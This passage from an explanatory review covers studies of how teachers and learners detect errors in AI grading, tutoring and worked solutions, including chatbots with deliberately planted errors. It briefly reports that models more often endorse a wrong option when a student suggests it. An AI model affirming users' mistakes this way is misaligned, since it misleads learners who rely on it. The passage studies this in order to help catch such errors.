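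How much this matters depends on what the marks decide. Selecting the team by the model's totals would have produced the same five students as the official marks. In an earlier round, which narrows about 350 candidates to between 35 and 40, the model's top 40 included only 31 of the official top 40. If 40 went through, nine students would have lost their places under the model's marking.

Reviewing only flagged answers is easiest to defend for homework and practice tests, where a wrong mark does little harm and students can question it. Before relying on the flags, a teacher should mark a random sample of the unflagged answers. In the Olympiad exams, a sample of 100 unflagged parts would have contained about five with a difference of more than a point.

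Flags can also help find wrong reference answers, but how well they work depends on the model. *Physics* (2025), which presents a set of university problems, describes a search for problems where two Qwen models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. People re-solved 122 of these problems and confirmed only six wrong references. Ansari and colleagues reviewed 250 questions that a much stronger model had apparently failed and found that 143 were defective. Their count included ambiguous questions, which accounts for some of the gap.

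### Reviewing a sample

Checking a random sample of marked answers shows how reliable the marking is, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected. Suppose a teacher checks 60 of 600 marked answers and finds no mistakes. Each wrong mark had a 90 percent chance of being left out of the sample. If there were 28 wrong marks, the sample would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). The teacher therefore can't rule out two dozen wrong marks among the other 540.

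Checking a sample is more useful if the teacher applies what they learn from it to the rest of the answers. For *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025), a graduate student marked 600 model solutions, and an experienced teacher independently marked 60 of them. The two discussed their differences and agreed on how to apply the marking scheme, and the student then revised the other 540 marks.

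Sampling suits decisions about a whole system, such as whether a model grader is good enough for next term's homework. It is hard to defend for final exam grades, where each student needs a correct mark. In tutoring, checking a sample of old chats could show how often LearnLM makes mistakes, but pupils read each message immediately, so they would already have seen errors such as the claim that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2.

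## Students as the last check

The tutors in the LearnLM trial read every message before a pupil saw it. Most students who ask a chatbot for help have no such tutor, so they have to catch its errors themselves.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often learners notice errors while they study. They built an introductory statistics chatbot and programmed it to make certain factual errors about the lesson topic. Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Li's university, describes the experiment.

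The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems in a setting similar to an online course and used the chatbot as they saw fit. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. Every reply had a button under it for reporting problems. The researchers told participants to report anything wrong and offered a small bonus for doing so.

On average, participants had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent in a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

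Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the drop in accuracy suggests that most were misled. If every unreported error counts as accepted, the false acceptance rate f is 0.85. If a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, an answer accepted by a learner with this rate is at most 82 percent likely to be correct, barely better than the 80 percent without the learner's check.

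Li and colleagues call the design quasi-experimental, which usually means that assignment to groups was not fully random. Differences between the groups could therefore explain part of the gap, though 30 points is a lot to explain this way.

Many participants had a reason for not checking replies. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, but beginners often know too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

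Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores most among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. Li suggests that teachers introduce such chatbots only after students have learned the basics, for instance when they are revising for a test.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of AI feedback in statistics education, cites earlier research which found that students have more trouble detecting an error when the feedback calls their own wrong answer correct. The models Arvin tested made this kind of error more often when a student suggested a wrong option.

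### Shorter answers and expressed doubt

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, the same group (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) then tested two changes meant to make errors easier to catch: shortening the chatbot's replies and making it always express uncertainty.

Students caught more of the errors in logic when the replies were shorter, perhaps because they had less text to search. But they did not consult the textbook or the web more often.

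Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed doubt, but the effect on their learning was mixed. A warning on every reply can only lower trust in correct and wrong answers alike, because it doesn't help learners tell them apart. Some learners stopped relying on the chatbot without putting the effort into anything else. The researchers conclude that the warnings need to be more credible.

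### Students told to judge every solution

Engineering students at Duke University did far better in a survey by Deutsch and Oca. Each of the 38 students saw four multiple-choice questions, each with GPT-5.1's chosen option and a brief explanation, and had to say whether each solution was correct. Two of the solutions were wrong, and they contained errors that GPT-5.1 repeated in most of its attempts.

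| Solution shown | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, correct | 26 | 12 |

In the two subjects, the students rejected wrong solutions 94.7 and 89.5 percent of the time, and correct ones 10.5 and 31.6 percent of the time. Over both subjects, the false acceptance rate f was 0.08 and the false rejection rate r was 0.21. One sentence in the paper's results states that the students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the counts show the opposite. At these rates, if a model is right 80 percent of the time, an answer that a student accepts has a 0.98 probability of being correct.

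One likely reason for the difference is that the Duke survey required respondents to decide four times whether a solution was right. The statistics learners also knew that they should report errors, and could earn money by doing so, but they could ignore the button and carry on with the lesson. LeanSide now makes students confirm every translated step for a similar reason.

The format may also have made students suspicious. They rejected 57 percent of the solutions, although only half were wrong. A student who expects most answers to be right would probably reject fewer solutions, both right and wrong.

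The two studies also differed in more than their instructions. The Duke students had taken or were taking a course in the subject, while many of the statistics learners were new to theirs. The survey used short solutions about basic concepts, and its students were volunteers from one university. Its two wrong solutions are too few to represent the errors that models make. A better comparison would show the same solutions to similar students and vary only whether they had to give a verdict.

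Duke students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had judged an AI answer correctly, as most confidence ratings were high whether or not the judgement was right. Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements (rank correlation −0.36). Incorrect judgements included rejecting correct answers as well as accepting wrong ones, so this correlation doesn't show that frequent users were more likely to accept wrong answers.

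Caution can also come from not understanding the solution. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) asked 20 trainee physics teachers to find the electric field of a charged rod, and then to give the problem to ChatGPT or Gemini. All 20 AI solutions were correct. After one reading, 16 of the trainees leaned towards accepting the solution but wanted to check something first, and the other four did not accept it.

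Eight trainees had solved the problem at least in part, and they examined things like the signs, the units and the logic of the procedure. The other 12 had trouble following the integrals. One wrote that they could not accept the solution "because I do not know whether they are correct". These trainees were right to hold back, but they would have reacted the same way to a wrong solution. The activity also encouraged caution, because the trainees had first listed what they would look for in a classmate's solution. More of them might have accepted the solution at once if the problem had been simpler.

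### A plausible error in power engineering

Students may miss errors in a solution even when they know it contains some. In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe an exam question from a power systems course at Georgia Tech. They gave 30 students a solution by ChatGPT o1 and asked them to identify, explain and correct its errors.

The problem concerned reactive power, which flows back and forth between a source and a load without doing any work. Engineers try to keep it small, and they measure how well they succeed by the power factor, P/√(P² + Q²), where P is the real power and Q the reactive power that the source supplies. Here P was always 50 W, but the load's demand for reactive power varied between −36 and 60 volt-amperes reactive (VAr). Students had to choose an inductor that was always connected and a capacitor with a switch to make the lowest power factor over this range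 as high as possible.

Q is zero at one level of demand when the switch is open and at another when it is closed. ChatGPT put these two points at the ends of the range, −36 and 60. Halfway between them, at 12, the magnitude of Q is 48 VAr whether the switch is open or closed, and the power factor falls to 50/√(50² + 48²), or 0.72. The best design puts the two points at −12 and 36, which keeps the magnitude of Q at or below 24 VAr and the power factor at or above 0.90.

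ChatGPT also misstated how large Q would become with its own design, and claimed that no better design was possible. A student could have disproved that claim by moving both points inward by 10 VAr, to −26 and 50, which lowers the largest Q from 48 to 38.

Eleven of the 30 students found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. About half corrected the main errors. One student solved the problem before reading ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and didn't know how to continue. Solving a problem first is usually a good check, but it fails when the student and the model make the same mistake.

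In 2023, an earlier class examined a GPT-4 solution to a similar problem. The solution contained nearly a dozen errors, many of them obvious, and 21 of the 28 students found all or nearly all of them. The classes and problems were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that errors become harder to find as models improve. They also become rarer. OpenAI's next model, o3, got both power factor problems essentially right.

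### Learning from wrong feedback

In the earlier trial of ChatGPT's algebra and statistics hints, Bhandari removed every wrong hint before learners saw it. A later trial that again involved Pardos and Bhandari left errors in on purpose. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked on 12 mathematics problems. One group received no feedback, and the other three received AI feedback that was wrong in none, half or all cases. All learners answered the same test questions before and after each lesson.

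Learners whose feedback was always correct improved significantly, and so did those whose feedback was always wrong. Both groups gained more than learners without feedback. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Learners who received only wrong feedback reported more confusion and spent more time on the problems than those who received none. Learners also rated feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and those who knew more beforehand were better at recognizing wrong feedback.

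This explanation may also account for the middle group's result, because feedback that is always wrong is easier to distrust than feedback that is sometimes right. The trial didn't test that idea, and a non-significant gain can still be real. Current models answer most course problems correctly, so the group that received only wrong feedback is the least like ordinary use.

Steinbach and colleagues measured the change between two tests, whereas the statistics experiment measured accuracy on practice problems that learners solved while the chatbot was misleading them. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict, even though errors cut accuracy by more than half in the statistics experiment. Steinbach and colleagues used identical questions in both tests, so familiarity may have contributed to the gains.

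### Checks without an answer key

Engelhardt recommends that students write down the units, sign and rough size they expect before seeing the model's answer, so they have something to check it against. Students can try several of Engelhardt's other checks on a short mechanics problem.

A ball of mass 0.2 kg falls from rest, and the air resistance on it is 0.1 kg/s times its speed. How far does it fall in the first two seconds? Suppose a model correctly finds that the speed after t seconds is

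v = gτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where g is 9.8 m/s² and τ is the mass divided by the resistance coefficient, here 2 s. This gives 12.4 m/s after two seconds. The model then takes half of this as the average speed and multiplies it by the time, which gives a distance of 12.4 m. The general formula for its answer is

d = ½gτt(1 − e^(−t/τ))

This is wrong, because the average speed is half the final speed only when the acceleration is constant.

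| Check | Calculation | Verdict on the 12.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Units | m/s² × s × s = m | Passes |
| Order of magnitude | Without air resistance the ball falls ½gt² = 19.6 m, so the answer should be somewhat smaller | Passes |
| Known case | As the air resistance approaches zero, the formula becomes ½gt² | Passes |
| Limiting case | After a long time the ball should fall at a steady 19.6 m/s, but the formula gives 9.8 m/s | Fails |
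| Self-consistency | The derivative of the distance at 2 s should be 12.4 m/s, but it is 9.8 m/s | Fails |

The wrong answer passes three checks, including the popular one of switching off air resistance. A student who stopped there would accept it.

Another method gives the right distance without an integral. In two seconds, gravity gives the ball a momentum of 0.2 × 9.8 × 2 = 3.92 kg m/s. At 12.4 m/s, the ball has 2.48 kg m/s, so air resistance has removed 1.44 kg m/s. Because the resistance is 0.1 kg/s times the speed, the momentum it removes is 0.1 kg/s times the distance. The distance is therefore 1.44 / 0.1 = 14.4 m.

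The student can also calculate the fall step by step in a spreadsheet. In each step, the ball moves at the speed it had at the start of that step, and its speed then changes according to the forces at that moment. In a convergence check, the student repeats the calculation with smaller steps to see whether the result approaches a fixed value.

| Length of step (s) | Distance after 2 s (m) |
|---|---|
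| 0.5 | 12.40 |
| 0.25 | 13.47 |
| 0.125 | 13.96 |
| 0.0625 | 14.19 |

The first row appears to confirm the model's wrong answer, but this is a coincidence. The later rows show that the calculation had not yet converged. Each change is about half the one before, so the remaining error is about as large as the last change, 0.23 m. Adding this to the last value gives 14.4 m again.

None of these checks tests whether the equation is right. If the exercise had specified that air resistance grows with the square of the speed, and the model had not accounted for this, 14.4 m would be wrong but would still pass every check.

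Asking the model again is the weakest check Engelhardt describes, because the model may repeat its mistake. Engelhardt cites interviews with 19 physics undergraduates. The productive users gave their AI tool small steps and checked constantly, while those who relied on it too much formed false assumptions about their own simulations.

### Whether practice in judging solutions helps

Some teachers now make checking for errors part of the coursework. Engelhardt gives students simulations with planted errors, such as a wrong sign in a force or a time step ten times too long, and grades the students' diagnoses. Engelhardt knows of no controlled studies of how students learn computational physics with AI agents, but researchers have tested similar exercises in other courses.

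In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing students to judge an AI solution, with 24 groups of three in an introductory physics lab. Fifteen groups solved a problem about a ball rolling down a slope. The other nine critiqued a solution that OpenAI's o4-mini had produced for the same problem, guided by 15 questions about its description, physics, mathematics and logic. Both activities took about 30 minutes.

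All the groups then judged o4-mini's solution to a harder problem, which asked for a plot of the height of a small sphere rolling inside a spinning bowl. The solution set up much of the physics but skipped the numerical integration needed for the plot and described the motion only in general terms.

Many groups that had practised by solving a problem gave the solution high marks because it looked polished. Several others doubted it for the wrong reasons, such as their own misconceptions about the physics. The groups that had practised critiquing were more likely to raise the same faults as the experts, including the missing integration and an undefined symbol.

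Borse and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. They describe patterns in the groups' answers but don't count them, and the two kinds of practice took place in different lab sections. The guiding questions also covered the same categories as the form the groups later used to rate the solution, so some of the benefit may come from knowing the form.

Judging AI solutions can also replace part of an exam. *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) describes two midterms in a strength of materials course with 24 students. On half the questions, students had to find and correct any errors in a solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged 21.2 out of 25 on these questions and 19.1 on ordinary ones. Rape suggests that a student who cannot start a problem alone can still say something useful about a finished solution.

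The exception was a question on stress concentration, where Rape considered the solution fundamentally flawed. Students averaged 18 points for judging that solution and 21.3 for solving the problem themselves. This is only one question, with about 12 students in each group, but it suggests that students may have scored well when judging other solutions partly because those solutions were mostly right.

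Teachers also have to check a model's list of planted errors. Rape asked Claude for a solution that was "85% correct", with a separate list of its errors. In a problem about a rigid beam held by a pin and two rods, Claude listed an equation for the turning forces as wrong, but its "corrected" version is the same equation with every sign reversed, so the two are equivalent. Claude also wrote in the list that both rods must stretch equally. By its own distances, one rod is four times as far from the pin as the other, so it must stretch four times as much.

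The largest comparison, *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026), followed 220 students through six homework assignments in an algorithms course at Purdue University. The last exercise of each assignment was hard enough that ChatGPT-4o usually failed. The researchers randomly assigned students' study groups either to solve it or to evaluate ChatGPT's attempt, explaining any errors and how serious they were. The groups swapped roles after the third assignment.

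The midterm gives the clearest comparison, because each student had done only one kind of exercise by then. Students who had evaluated solutions averaged 60.7 out of 101, and those who had solved the problems averaged 61.8. The difference is not significant (95 percent interval from −4.8 to 2.6 points). By the final exam, everyone had done both. On topics from the second half of the course, students who had evaluated solutions scored 46.4 percent and those who had solved problems scored 45.9 percent.

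Each exam also had a question that needed the same main idea as one of the homework exercises. Neither question showed a significant difference, but only the final exam tested this properly, because the midterm question was so hard that the typical student got no points.

These results don't prove that the two activities are equally good. The exercise was worth only 10 of the 100 points in each assignment, so even a real difference might have had little effect on exam scores. More importantly, on the exams students had to solve problems, not judge solutions. Dickey and colleagues acknowledge that practice in evaluating solutions might improve skills they did not measure, such as recognizing subtle flaws or knowing when to trust a model.

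In the survey after the final exam, 77 percent of respondents said the exercises had not changed how they studied. Dickey and colleagues propose asking students for more than a list of faults. Students could find the first invalid step, construct an input on which the algorithm fails, and then repair the algorithm.
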